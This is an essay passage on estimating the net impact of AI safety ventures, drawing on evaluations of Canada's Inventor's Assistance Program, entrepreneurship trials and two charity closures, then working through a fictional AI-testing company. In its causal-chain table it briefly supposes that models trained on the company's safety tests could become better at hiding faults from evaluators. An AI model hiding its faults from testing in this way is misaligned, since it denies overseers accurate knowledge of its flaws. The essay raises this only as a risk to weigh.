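Nobody seems to have checked AI safety advisers' verdicts against later results, but researchers have checked the verdicts of people who review inventions. In 1976 the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, launched the Inventor's Assistance Program, which reviewed new product ideas for a fee and advised inventors whether to continue. By 2000 it had reviewed more than 13,000 ideas. Thomas Åstebro, who studied technological change at the University of Toronto, later surveyed its clients with several colleagues. They asked whether the inventions had ever sold and what inventors did after the program advised them to stop.

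### How a review worked

To get a review, an inventor filled in a questionnaire and sent a description of the idea, with any sketches, test reports or patent applications. By then the average inventor had spent about 6,600 Canadian dollars on development (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007, *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success of New Product Ideas*). A review cost 262 Canadian dollars in 1995. Fees covered about half of the programme's expenses, and the government paid the rest (Åstebro and Bernhardt, 1999, *The Social Rate of Return to Canada's Inventor's Assistance Program*).

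An analyst, usually an engineer, searched databases and looked for similar ideas in the Centre's library of past reviews. Analysts avoided talking to the inventor, because they thought the most useful thing they could offer was an impartial outsider's view. They rated each idea on 37 criteria, giving an A for very good, a B for moderate and a C for a critical flaw. These are some of the criteria:

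- Functional performance: does the invention work better than the alternatives?
- Development risk: how uncertain is the path from its present state to a finished product?
- Protection: can patents or trade secrets stop others from copying it?
- Existing competition: will products already on sale make entry difficult and costly?
- Profitability: will it earn more than other investments would?
- Societal benefits: will it be of general benefit to society?

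The analyst then chose an overall grade from A to E by judgement, without a formula. An idea with a critical flaw usually got a D or an E, however good the rest of it was. A D typically meant that similar products were already on the market, and an E meant that the Centre thought the idea had a technical fault nobody could correct. If an idea had few flaws or none, the analyst more or less added up its ratings. Colleagues criticised the assessment at a meeting, and the group agreed on a final grade. The whole assessment took five to seven hours of work. The inventor received the 37 ratings and a recommendation, and was free to ignore both.

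The analysts were quite systematic. In *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, Åstebro and Elhedhli found that a model counting only an idea's good and bad ratings could reproduce about 92% of the analysts' correct forecasts.

### How well the grades predicted sales

Most inventions failed whatever their grade. In *The Return to Independent Invention*, Åstebro (2003) studied 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. About 60% of those 75 lost money, so only about 30 of the 1,091 made a profit. The typical inventor, who had only one invention, got nothing back. But six inventions returned more than 1,400%, which raised the average return on the whole collection to 11.4%. A share of every invention would have returned more than a risk-free investment but less than a typical early-stage venture fund.

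Åstebro and Koehler compared the grades with inventors' answers to two telephone surveys. They counted an idea as a success if the inventor had ever started to sell it, even at a loss.

| Final grade | Recommendation | Ideas, 1989–93 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Develop it | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B | May go ahead, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
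| C | Go ahead, with modest returns likely | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D | Doubtful, advise against going further | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E | Stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |
| All | | 559 | 11% | 465 | 9% |

In the first period, the reviewers judged inventions very well. They advised 73% of inventors to stop, and fewer than 4% of those inventors' ideas reached the market, compared with 30% of the others. Among the inventions that sold, those with better grades also had higher returns. The median return was +26% for an A or B, −13% for a C and −29% for a D.

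The ratings predicted success less well in the second period, when reviewers gave a D to more than four ideas in five and hardly ever used A or E. Of the ideas rated A, B or C, 18% reached the market, compared with 7% of the rest. That gap is too large to put down to chance, but it is much smaller than in the first period, and 26 of the 40 successful inventions had a D.

The reviewers recognised 45 of the 60 successful inventions in the first period, but only 14 of 40 in the second. Åstebro and Koehler nevertheless conclude that the reviewers went on forecasting accurately, since they were right about 79% of all ideas in the first period and 81% in the second. That overall rate is less informative, because a reviewer who rejected every idea in the second period would have been right 91% of the time without recognising any successful inventions.

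Åstebro and Koehler argue that the reviewers were also too optimistic about the ideas they liked, because they compared each idea with a few similar ones and paid too little attention to how seldom any invention sells. The evidence for this is weaker, because the reviewers gave grades, not probabilities, and the researchers had to infer probabilities by treating every A, B or C as a forecast of success. Yet a C indicated only modest returns, and the senior analyst, before seeing any statistics, had said that the Centre expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed, which was about right. The remedy they suggest is still a good one. An inventor with a B may think she has an excellent chance, and a table like the one above would show her that it is about one in five.

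Four of the 37 criteria (profitability, development risk, functional performance and protection) predicted sales in the first period about as well as the reviewers did. The reviewers relied on those four and on several others that didn't help. A formula based on the four did considerably worse on the later ideas, so criteria that worked in one decade may not work in the next.

Outside reviewers aren't always this skilled. Åstebro and Koehler cite a test of 51 experienced venture capitalists, whose average accuracy in judging early-stage projects was between 17% and 40%, while a simple statistical model was 60% accurate. The Centre's analysts probably benefited from a fixed procedure and critical colleagues.

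### What inventors did with the advice

Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007) found in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* that 29% of inventors kept spending money and 51% kept spending time after the Centre advised them to stop. They used the second of the two surveys, which reached 780 inventors according to The Long and Short's *Ideas Aren't Everything*. They call the advice "highly diagnostic", which fits the first period better than the second.

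Optimistic inventors spent 166% more than pessimistic ones after being advised to quit. Inventors were more confident in their own judgement than the general population, but the most confident were no more likely to carry on than the rest. Adomdza reported the same pattern in a thesis on the Centre's clients, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, and added that inventors who overrated their control over events were also more likely to continue. Expecting things to turn out well therefore seems to have mattered more than confidence in one's ability to judge an invention.

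Past spending mattered too. An inventor who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Money or time that can't be recovered is a sunk cost, and it shouldn't affect the decision to continue. Two inventors who each need $5,000 to finish and have the same chance of selling should make the same choice, even if one has already spent $500 and the other $50,000. Many people find sunk costs hard to ignore, because stopping means admitting that the money is gone.

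The link between past and future spending also has innocent explanations. Some kinds of invention are expensive at every stage, and some inventors are richer than others. Past spending can also pay for something useful, such as a working prototype, that makes the invention cheaper to finish. A survey can't easily separate these explanations from a reluctance to accept a loss. Adomdza's finding that inventors who had put in more time were more likely to discount the advice is more relevant to self-deception, because it concerns what they thought of the advice and not only what they spent. But people who have worked on an invention for years may also know more about it than the reviewer does.

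After three years, the founder of the testing company will have sunk costs too, and not only financial ones. If a reviewer tells her that her clean reports mainly help developers release models sooner, she has to accept that her work may have done harm, which is harder than accepting that it was wasted.

### Whether the inventors were wrong to continue

Some rejected inventions reached the market, 15 in the first period and 26 in the second. The chances for people who persisted must have been better than the table suggests, because it also counts inventors who gave up and so had nothing to sell. If 51% of the inventors with a D or E in the second period carried on, about 13% of those who did so reached the market, not far below the 18% for inventions with better grades.

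This calculation also matters for judging the reviewers' skill, because a bad grade may have come true partly by making people quit. That could explain much of the difference between the grades in the second period. It can't explain the difference in the first period, when the same assumption gives rejected inventors who persisted a 7% chance, against 30% for the others. Åstebro and Koehler also report that an earlier statistical analysis, by Åstebro and a co-author, found that the advice itself had only a small effect on whether an idea reached the market. Randomly withholding some reviews would have been a better test, but nobody did that.

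Most people who reached the market after ignoring a D seem to have lost money. The median return of −29% doesn't reflect the best results, though, and six of Åstebro's 1,091 inventions paid extraordinarily well. An inventor with a D might decide that a tiny chance of a fortune is worth a few thousand dollars. In a laboratory experiment, Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2015, *Skewness seeking*) found that both students and executives took more risks when a gamble offered a small chance of a very large prize. They found no sign that people enjoyed risk for its own sake, which left the other two explanations they tested, both of them mistakes about the odds: optimism and a tendency to give small probabilities too much weight.

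Inventors may also know things that reviewers don't. The Centre's analysts spent less than a day on each idea and never met the inventor, so they couldn't judge her skill or determination. She might also have a customer she hadn't mentioned. But if private knowledge were the main reason inventors carried on, persistence should depend mostly on facts about the invention. It also depended on the inventor's general optimism, which is no evidence about whether a particular product will sell.

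Other inventors simply like inventing. At least 22% of those whom the Centre advised to stop went on spending time but no money, as one would expect of hobbyists. Business owners also often persist for years despite low returns, and *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* argues that standard theories of risk and return don't fully explain why. An inventor who enjoys the work hasn't made a mistake just because the invention never sells.

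This defends an inventor well but the founder of a safety venture poorly, because the founder's mistakes can harm people who had no say in them.

### What a review of a safety venture could copy

Fixed criteria would be easy to copy. A reviewer could ask of every venture whether somebody else would do the same work, whether it would help developers build more powerful models, and whether its approval would bring releases forward. She could also adopt the Centre's rule that one critical flaw is enough for a bad grade. Under that rule, an excellent team couldn't make up for a product that AI developers were about to build themselves, as Mehta concluded they were about to do with Coordinal's.

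Two panels could grade the same ventures separately to test whether the criteria give consistent results. Åstebro and Koehler cite a study in which 86 judges rated six products and agreed closely. But judges who agree can still all be wrong, and the researchers could identify the four useful criteria only because they knew which inventions had sold.

The Centre told about three quarters of its paying customers to stop, so it clearly wasn't just telling them what they wanted to hear. That independence is harder to reproduce in AI safety, where the people who know most about a plan often fund similar ventures, work for one or hope to. A donor could pay reviewers from outside the field in advance, whatever they conclude. The Centre trained its analysts for about two days and then supervised them closely for two weeks, so a structured procedure may make up for some lack of specialist knowledge.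 But a reviewer who doesn't understand how AI models work could still miss the most serious danger.

Reviewers of AI safety ventures could easily adopt the rule against meeting the inventor. In the Munich experiments, people with unearned confidence were more persuasive face to face, so a reviewer who reads only documents is less exposed to their influence. However, she also loses the chance to find out whether the founder is competent.

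A reviewer of AI safety ventures would struggle to assemble a large set of similar cases. The leader of MATS counted about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, and they do very different things. If the reviewer gave 5% of them an A, as the Centre did in its first period, she would have seven or eight top-rated ventures to learn from. She could add ventures that closed and plans that nobody carried out.

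Most safety ventures are more uncertain than a new household product, which would make her job harder too. Åstebro and Koehler found that about 4% of inventions with especially uncertain prospects reached the market, compared with 15% of the others. (Their paper prints the lower figure as 0.37, but the totals add up only if it is 0.037.) A favourable assessment was also a weaker predictor of whether an uncertain invention would reach the market, and the reviewers didn't allow for this enough.

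A bad grade should worry the founder less when reviewers give it often. In the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, she had a 25% chance of having chosen a harmful idea. If reviewers reject 60% of harmful ventures and 20% of good ones, a rejection raises that chance to 50%. If they reject 90% of harmful ventures but also 80% of good ones, it rises only to 27%. The Centre moved toward the second pattern when it began giving nearly everyone a D.

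The largest difference is how quickly and easily outcomes can be observed. Inventions that reached the market took about a year and a half on average, and asking one question by telephone was enough to find out whether an invention had done so. The Centre's staff made little use of this and learned about results mainly by clipping newspaper articles. Encouragingly, they became good at predicting sales even with so little feedback, but they could draw on a lifetime of seeing which products people buy. Nobody has comparable experience of preventing AI catastrophes.

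A reviewer of the testing company could still build a record of predictions that can be checked within two or three years. She could predict whether the company will find paying customers, whether developers will fix the faults it reports and whether any of them will delay a release because of it. If she predicted well, founders would have reason to take her seriously on those questions, but less reason to trust her opinion of net impact. The closest item to net impact on the Centre's list was "societal benefits", and Åstebro and Koehler could check the analysts' work only against sales and profits, so it remains unknown whether the analysts were good at predicting an invention's benefit to society.

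## Stopping rules set in advance: startup trials and two charities that closed

About half of the inventors whom the Canadian Innovation Centre advised to stop carried on. They heard the verdict after they had put money and hope into their ideas, and it came from a stranger whose judgement they could doubt. A founder can avoid both problems by setting her own stopping rule before she starts. A stopping rule is a commitment to close or change a project if a stated result does or does not appear by a stated date.

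Nobody seems to have tested stopping rules on AI safety ventures. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which startup founders learned to test their ideas as a scientist would, and from two charities that publicly explained why they closed programmes.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, ran the first of these experiments with 116 Italian startups. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined it with three more, covering 759 firms in total. They had good reason to think founders needed the help, because a national survey they cite found that entrepreneurs often skip even the cheapest ways of learning what an idea is worth.

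In each trial, the researchers randomly split the founders into two groups and gave both a free business course. Both groups learned to describe their company on a one-page chart and collect evidence through interviews, surveys and experiments. Every instructor taught both groups, so better teaching can't explain the results. One group could use these tools however it liked. The other had to write down a theory of why customers would value the product, derive predictions that might turn out false, test them, and then revise the theory.

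For example, a founder in London who sold electronics believed that customers wanted their problems solved and didn't care about technical details. He predicted that memory cards would sell better if he advertised them as solutions for particular devices. He tried this with some of his cards, which soon sold much better than the rest.

This training comes close to a stopping rule. A founder who has written down what she expects to see will find it harder to explain away a bad result. But Camuffo and colleagues don't describe founders deciding in advance what result, by what date, would make them close. The trials also compared one whole course with another, so they can't show how much such a threshold would add.

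Research assistants phoned the founders about once a month, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. The table shows how the founders who learned the scientific approach differed from the others. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the approach had no effect.

| Trial | Firms | Difference in share that closed (percentage points) | p-value | Difference in average revenue | p-value |
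|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 | 0.647 | +€10,799 | 0.125 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 | 0.044 | +€1,517 | 0.136 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 | 0.084 | +€3,254 | 0.027 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 | 0.035 | +€12,228 | 0.164 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 | 0.001 | +€6,999 | 0.030 |

About a third of the firms closed, so a difference of 9.8 points means roughly 39% in one group and 29% in the other. The original trial was too small to detect an effect of this size. Camuffo and colleagues also report that firms in the scientific group closed 2.7 weeks earlier on average. That average includes firms that never closed, so it may partly reflect the larger number of closures.

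The revenue result is much less reliable. One firm earned €1.49 million while most earned little or nothing. With about 380 firms in each group, that firm alone raised its group's average by about €3,900, more than half of the reported difference.

In the 2016 trial, the scientific group made more radical pivots, meaning major changes to what a company offers or to whom, but over all four trials the two groups made about the same number. Founders in the scientific group were 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice. The researchers think that theories help founders search in a more focused way, but they developed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

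No independent team appears to have repeated the work. FORRT's public catalogue of replications lists one successful replication of the 2020 study, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*. That replication is the 2024 paper, which shares three authors with the original and includes its 116 firms. As of August 2026, FORRT listed no replication of the 2024 paper, though it warns that the catalogue may be incomplete.

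### Why more closures can be a good result

A founder who closes a hopeless project gets back her time and any remaining money. The trial researchers call continuing with a bad idea a false positive and abandoning a good one a false negative. They argue in a post for the Innovation Growth Lab that their approach reduces both.

Closing more projects helps only if founders close the right ones. Suppose 60% of ideas are bad and would each waste €20,000 over the next year, while the other 40% would each earn €30,000. If ten more founders close at random, six of them save a total of €120,000 and the other four lose €120,000, so the group gains nothing. If nine of the ten had bad ideas, the group is €150,000 better off.

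The trials couldn't show what the closed firms would have earned. But the scientific group earned at least as much on average even though more of its firms had closed, so its founders probably didn't close many businesses that were about to make money.

Camuffo and colleagues explain the closures with a model in which a founder commits to an idea if she thinks its chance of success is above some minimum. Otherwise, she switches to her next idea if it looks good enough, and closes if it doesn't. Having a theory helps her find good ideas sooner, which should reduce closures. It also makes her aware of other possible outcomes, so she demands a higher chance of success before she commits. Closures rose, so the researchers infer that the added doubt had the stronger effect, although they didn't measure it directly.

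These founders doubted only whether customers would pay. A safety founder could benefit from the same kind of doubt, but she would also have to apply it to whether her product makes AI safer.

### No Lean Season

Every autumn, farm labourers in northern Bangladesh run short of work and food. No Lean Season, a programme of the American charity Evidence Action, gave poor households small sums, and later interest-free loans, so that a member could travel to find work.

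The early evidence was impressive. IGC's *Encouraging seasonal migration to mitigate the consequences of a seasonal famine* reports that households offered a subsidy were 61% more likely to send a migrant. Migrants' families ate the equivalent of an extra meal per person per day, and subsidized households were still more likely to send someone three years later. But a 2013 trial had given a warning when it failed to increase migration, possibly because of political violence that year. GiveWell's *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh* describes the overall results as mixed.

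GiveWell nevertheless named No Lean Season one of its top charities in November 2017, estimating that it did about five times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. The programme offered loans to 158,155 households that year, up from 16,268 the year before.

Evidence Action tested the expanded programme in a new randomised trial with researchers from Yale and other universities. The Global Innovation Fund's grant paid for a trial of the large-scale version. The researchers' preliminary analysis in 2018 found no effect on migration, income, food spending or calories. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status* gives three possible explanations: severe floods that year, some unknown reason why the programme can't work at that size, and loans that went to the wrong people.

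The researchers thought the last was the most likely. Local staff had targets for the number of loans, and the easiest way to meet a target is to lend to people who were going to travel anyway. If 90 of 100 borrowers would have travelled without the loan, staff can report 100 loans, but those loans caused only ten extra journeys.

GiveWell had expected the large programme to produce 80% of the extra migration seen in the most successful version of the earlier trials. It later cut that figure to 40%, which halved its estimate of the programme's value. Both percentages were educated guesses. GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed to remove the programme from GiveWell's list of top charities, and Evidence Action stopped raising money for it in November 2018.

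Evidence Action didn't close the programme at first. It had more than two years' funding left, so it changed the design and began another trial. It would decide what to do next based on the results, which were due from mid-2019. Then in February 2019 it heard allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe officials. Investigators couldn't confirm that anyone had paid a bribe, but they got limited cooperation from the partner, and Evidence Action had already ended the relationship. Finding a new partner and rebuilding might take one to two years.

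Evidence Action ended No Lean Season in June 2019, before the new results arrived. *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives both the failed trial and the lost partner as reasons, and stresses that Evidence Action isn't claiming migration subsidies don't work. It lists the criteria the charity applied, such as evidence and cost-effectiveness, but doesn't mention a level of migration below which the charity had promised to stop. The failed trial led Evidence Action to stop fundraising, but nobody can say whether it would also have led the charity to close the programme if the partner had stayed.

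The 2017 trial didn't measure one serious risk. In January 2019 a truck fell onto a shelter where migrant workers were sleeping and killed 13 people. Five came from households in the programme, and four of those were boys aged 15 to 17, whom its rules excluded. Evidence Action says the accident didn't drive its decision, and that its trials gave no sign that the programme had increased underage migration. It had looked into that risk before the accident. A founder who writes a stopping rule should also look into the harms her project might cause before they happen, because a rule about benefits alone won't detect them.

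### The Maternal Health Initiative

Sarah Eustis-Guthrie and Ben Williamson founded the Maternal Health Initiative in 2022 through the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, which had picked the idea after researching which health programmes do the most good per dollar. They planned to train nurses in Ghana to discuss contraception with women who had recently given birth. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Maternal Health Initiative*, they started with a grant of $220,000 and hoped to reach more than a million women within five years.

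Several trials had found that such advice makes women more likely to use contraception. The founders based part of their programme on one in Rwanda, which found a 15% increase. Before their own pilot, they set a target increase of about ten percentage points. They expected that reaching it would prevent the loss of a year of healthy life for every $105 spent, which would make the programme competitive with the best charities in global health (Eustis-Guthrie and Williamson, *Why We Shut Down*, 2024).

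The pilot ran in six hospitals in late 2023. The founders tested two versions, one at check-ups for new mothers and one at immunisation clinics for babies, and surveyed women before the nurses' training and again six weeks after it. They also phoned some of the women two weeks after the survey, since many would want to talk to their husbands first. Maternal Health Initiative published these figures in its closing statement:

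| Version and survey | Using contraception before | Using it after |
|---|---|---|
| Check-ups, surveyed on the day | 2% of 100 women | 5% of 106 women |
| Check-ups, by phone two weeks later | 0% of 50 | 22% of 41 |
| Immunisation clinics, surveyed on the day | 15.2% of 105 | 14.2% of 120 |
| Immunisation clinics, by phone two weeks later | 15.4% of 52 | 13.6% of 59 |

The immunisation version had clearly failed, but the check-up version had either missed the target or more than doubled it, depending on the survey. By a rough calculation, the survey on the day is consistent with anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 8, and the phone survey is consistent with a rise of 9 to 35 points. The phone result is based on nine women, and the founders suspected that the women they reached weren't typical. Founders determined to continue could easily have reported the phone survey's 22%. The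 target didn't settle whether to continue because it didn't specify which survey would count.

They closed for a different reason. Contraception after a birth is useful mainly if it prevents unwanted pregnancies, but the founders had measured only how many women used it. When they reread the research after the pilot, Eustis-Guthrie noticed a single line in a study from Burkina Faso reporting that the programme there had increased contraceptive use but had no effect on pregnancies. A study in Tanzania found the same, and one in Nepal found a reduction of less than 1%. A study in Bangladesh was more encouraging and found 19% fewer short gaps between births.

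Most of the women in the pilot were breastfeeding and not having sex, so they were already unlikely to become pregnant. The founders concluded that even a ten-point increase would have done too little good to justify the cost.

They had seen signs of this much earlier. Eustis-Guthrie told the 80,000 Hours podcast that in autumn 2022 they already disliked how the incubator's model converted contraceptive use into pregnancies avoided, and had read that couples in sub-Saharan Africa abstain for nine months on average after a birth. The experts they asked played this down. The founders decided to run the programme and return to their doubts in a year (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sarah Eustis-Guthrie on why she shut down her charity*). They did return to them, and this contributed more to the charity's closure than the ten-point target did.

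But the study from Burkina Faso came out in 2021, before the charity existed. A few days of reading about the weakest step in their argument might have saved the founders more than a year. They first tested whether nurses could persuade women to use contraception. That question was interesting to work on, but the answer didn't matter if contraception made no difference.

The founders chose to close without being forced to by a donor or adviser. Devex's *The case against funding postpartum family planning*, an opinion piece by one of them, says they still had funding and closed because the work wasn't valuable enough. They considered switching to another programme, but others already did that work well, and neither founder wanted to lead a new version alone. They gave the remaining money to other organisations. The venture took up most of two years, gave them many sleepless nights and left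 them with a lasting sense of personal failure.

### Why these founders were able to stop

Both organisations measured something that could disappoint them and set a time to review the result. This is harder than it sounds because people on the ground often want to please. In Ghana, nurses insisted that the counselling was going well at clinics where the founders had seen that nobody was doing it. Some hospitals claimed in their records that every woman had received counselling and accepted contraception. Founders who relied on these reports would have had no reason to stop.

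Evidence Action also had outsiders who would notice if it ignored its trial's results, because university researchers had the data and GiveWell was waiting for the findings. The founders in Ghana had much less outside scrutiny. They suspect people would have been more enthusiastic if they had buried the awkward studies and insisted they were succeeding, and Eustis-Guthrie didn't fully trust their advisers to tell them frankly if they were failing. Their decision to close depended mostly on their own honesty, which makes it admirable but a poor model for others. A stopping rule is also weaker if the organisation can rewrite it alone, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

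In both cases, funders made it easier to close. Evidence Action could ask donors to let it move unspent grants to its other programmes, and the donors in Ghana supported the closure. The Ghana founders also describe an aid worker who realised six months into a three-year project that it was aimed at the wrong problem. The options were to return the whole grant, part of which was already spent, or to continue, and the project continued. If a founder has spent $150,000 of a $900,000 grant and must repay all of it to stop, they have to find $150,000 elsewhere. They can avoid this by continuing, even if the remaining $750,000 is wasted. The funder could fix this by agreeing at the start to write off money already spent and to pay staff for a few months after a closure.

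Closing is also easier for an organisation with other work or few staff. Evidence Action had other programmes, and the charity in Ghana had only three employees when it closed. A founder with fifty staff and no other source of income would find the same decision much harder.

Charities rarely publish an account of staying open when they should have closed, so these cases can't show how often stopping rules work. If twenty charities get results that should close them under their own rules, but only three close, and those three write about it, readers will see three rules that worked and none of the seventeen that failed. Eustis-Guthrie and Williamson give the example of Heifer International, which lets donors pay for livestock for poor farmers. One of GiveWell's founders saw a 2005 evaluation and said it showed limited effectiveness, but Heifer hasn't published the study and still raises millions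 for this work.

The existing accounts may also make the decision to close look tidier than it was. GiveWell praised No Lean Season for "unusually strong self-analysis and transparency", and readers of the Ghana founders' announcement congratulated them on their integrity. Such praise makes closing easier, which is good, but also gives founders a reason to describe a messy ending as a principled one. Both organisations resisted this fairly well, since each published details that complicate its story.

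A public register of stopping rules would help with both problems. Researchers often register trials so that nobody can hide a disappointing study, and Camuffo and colleagues registered theirs. If founders registered their stopping rules, outsiders could count how many founders reached their limit and carried on.

### What a safety venture could measure instead

The founders in Ghana could in principle have waited to see how many women became pregnant. The founder of the testing company can't wait for a catastrophe, so she has to base her stopping rule on earlier signs, which can mislead her just as contraceptive use misled them.

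The easiest sign to count is how many AI developers adopt her tests. She might decide to close unless three do so within 18 months. But the developers most willing to adopt them are probably those that already test carefully, just as the people in Bangladesh most willing to take a travel loan were probably those already planning to travel. If two of her three customers were already running similar tests, she has changed what only one developer does. A developer might also buy the tests, say so publicly and ignore the results. Counting customers could also understate her impact, if other developers copy her published methods without buying the tests. She would learn more by recording which tests each developer runs before she approaches it, and checking again a year later.

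Findings that changed a decision are closer to what she cares about. If a developer delays a release after reading her report, the report may have prevented harm, or the developer may have been short of computing power and going to delay anyway. She will mostly hear about such decisions from customers who like her, and they have as much reason to be polite as the nurses did. She could ask each developer to write down its planned release date and safeguards before it opens the report. Even then, she would miss faults that developers fix in advance because they know she will look for them.

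A founder could watch for mission drift by tracking the share of revenue that comes from capabilities work, but it is hard to decide what to count. A test of whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack also measures how well it carries out long tasks, and she can call the income from it safety revenue. The share can also fall while the harm grows. If her annual revenue rises from $1 million to $10 million and the share falls from 20% to 10%, her income from capabilities work rises from $200,000 to $1 million. The share doesn't account for any insight that leaks to developers without earning her anything.

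She can reduce some of these problems by using several signs together, but only if she decides beforehand how to combine them. Suppose she picks five independent signs, and a useless company has a 20% chance of doing well on each by luck. If she continues when any one looks good, a useless company has a 67% chance of surviving.

Even a well-chosen sign of success takes time to become reliable. Suppose a useful testing company would see an average of four releases a year delayed after its reports, and a useless one would see one, because developers sometimes delay for other reasons. If delays occur at random and the founder closes the company if there are fewer than two in the first year, she has a 9% chance of closing a useful company and a 74% chance of closing a useless one. If she waits two years and closes it if there are fewer than four, the figures improve to 4% and 86%. The extra year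 is worthwhile if the worst a failing company does is waste money, but much less so if the company may be doing harm, because the harm continues while she waits.

She therefore needs a separate rule that can close the company early if it does too much harm. Suppose her reports delay four releases by two weeks each, and her clean reports bring six others forward by a month each. Under a rule that counts only delays, this would be a successful year, even though the world gained eight weeks to prepare for new models and lost about 26.

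## A review procedure, worked through for one venture

A stopping rule limits the damage from a bad estimate, but only once the company is running. Before she starts, the founder of the testing company could try to get a better estimate. Warning her about overconfidence probably won't be enough. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony write in *Before You Make That Big Decision…* that knowing about biases has done little to improve business decisions. A fixed procedure has a better chance of improving her estimate, because she follows it whether or not she feels biased.

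The review below has five steps. Researchers have tested some of them separately, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on an AI safety venture. The company, reviewers and figures in the example are fictional.

The founder plans to turn her automated tests into two products. One is an audit, in which her staff run the tests on a developer's model and write a report. The other is a software licence, which lets a developer generate new tests and run them whenever it likes. She expects the licence to bring in most of her income.

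### The causal chain

She starts by listing, in order, everything that has to happen for the company to do good. She gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and then does the same for the harms. Her estimate covers three years and is measured in points, where one point is the good that a capable safety researcher does in that time.

| Effect of the company | Links in the chain | Chance that all hold | Points if they do | Expected points |
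|---|---|---|---|---|
| It prevents serious harm | Developers buy the tests (80%); the tests find a serious fault that nobody else would have found in time (50%); the developer fixes it (50%); the fault would have done serious harm (70%) | 14% | +100 | +14 |
| Clean reports speed up releases | Developers buy the tests (80%); a clean report brings a release forward (25%); the lost time would have mattered (50%) | 10% | −10 | −1 |
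| Developers train models on the tests | Developers buy the tests (80%); one of them uses the tests for training (25%); its models become more capable or better at hiding faults (50%) | 10% | −10 | −1 |
| She and her first engineer give up research jobs | Certain | 100% | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | | | +10 |

Two rows account for the counterfactual. The first row counts only faults that nobody else would have found in time, and the last row subtracts the research that she and her engineer would have done instead. A total above zero therefore means the company is better than the alternative.

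The total is sensitive to errors in her estimates. If each of the four probabilities in the first row is ten percentage points too high, the chance that all four links hold falls from 14% to 6.7%, and her total falls to about +2.7. The harms are just as uncertain, because she had no particular reason to assume that a model trained on her tests would do a tenth as much harm as her company's success would do good. If the two were equal, the total would be +1. She spent two days on the first row and twenty minutes on the next two, so she should go back and give the harms the same effort.

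Splitting a good plan into a chain of links can also make it look hopeless. Ten links with an 80% chance each give the whole plan an 11% chance, which is too low if several of the links describe the same event.

No experiment shows that founders who write out such a chain judge their net impact better, but there is some evidence that people think more carefully when they expect to explain their reasoning. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes an experiment in which groups chose an employee for a home for young offenders. Groups that expected to write a letter about how they reached their judgement considered more of the candidates' attributes, and did so more consistently. The founder should therefore write her chain for a reader who will question it.

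She will find few published examples to copy. Schmied's 60% covers the whole field of AI safety and has no breakdown. Kidd's figures for MATS record which jobs its alumni took, but not how much good or harm they did there.

### What happened to similar companies

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member privately estimated how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had needed from the same stage, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

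The expert already knew about the other teams when he made his first forecast, but he didn't use that knowledge until somebody asked. Reference-class forecasting makes the question routine. The forecaster collects similar past projects, finds out how they ended and places the new project among them. Flyvbjerg reports that, on average, rail projects cost 45% more than forecast and attracted 51% fewer passengers. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with the usual forecasting techniques on data from real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time.

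The founder can't forecast her net impact from past safety ventures, because nobody knows what theirs was. But she can use the records of similar companies to estimate single links in the chain. She finds 24 companies that set out to sell tests of AI models or similar security tests, and learns that nine of them still had paying customers after three years. That is 38%, well below the 80% she had assumed. Using 38% in the first three rows lowers her total from +10 to +3.6. The expected harms fall too, since tests that nobody buys can't speed up a release.

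Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, say that 20 to 30 projects are typically enough to get started. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) describes a conflict between having enough cases and keeping them similar to the new one. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), finding good comparable projects with valid data takes more time than any other part of the method. The founder also has to look hard for failures, because companies that closed quietly are difficult to find. Flyvbjerg accepts that unfamiliar technologies have few precedents, which is a serious limitation for anything involving advanced AI.

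She objects that her odds must be better than 38% because two developers have already expressed interest. She may be right, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that such adjustments can bring the optimism back unless objective evidence supports them. She could check how many of the 24 companies had interested customers at the same stage. She writes down both totals but still believes the total of +10.

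### Arguing the other side

Next she argues that her company will do harm. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

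The founder can check for bias by asking whether she would give a piece of evidence as much weight if it had pointed the other way. In a trial run, a developer fixed both of the faults she had found, and she takes this as proof that developers act on reports. If the developer had ignored both, she would have said that two faults were too few to show anything, so the two fixes don't show much either.

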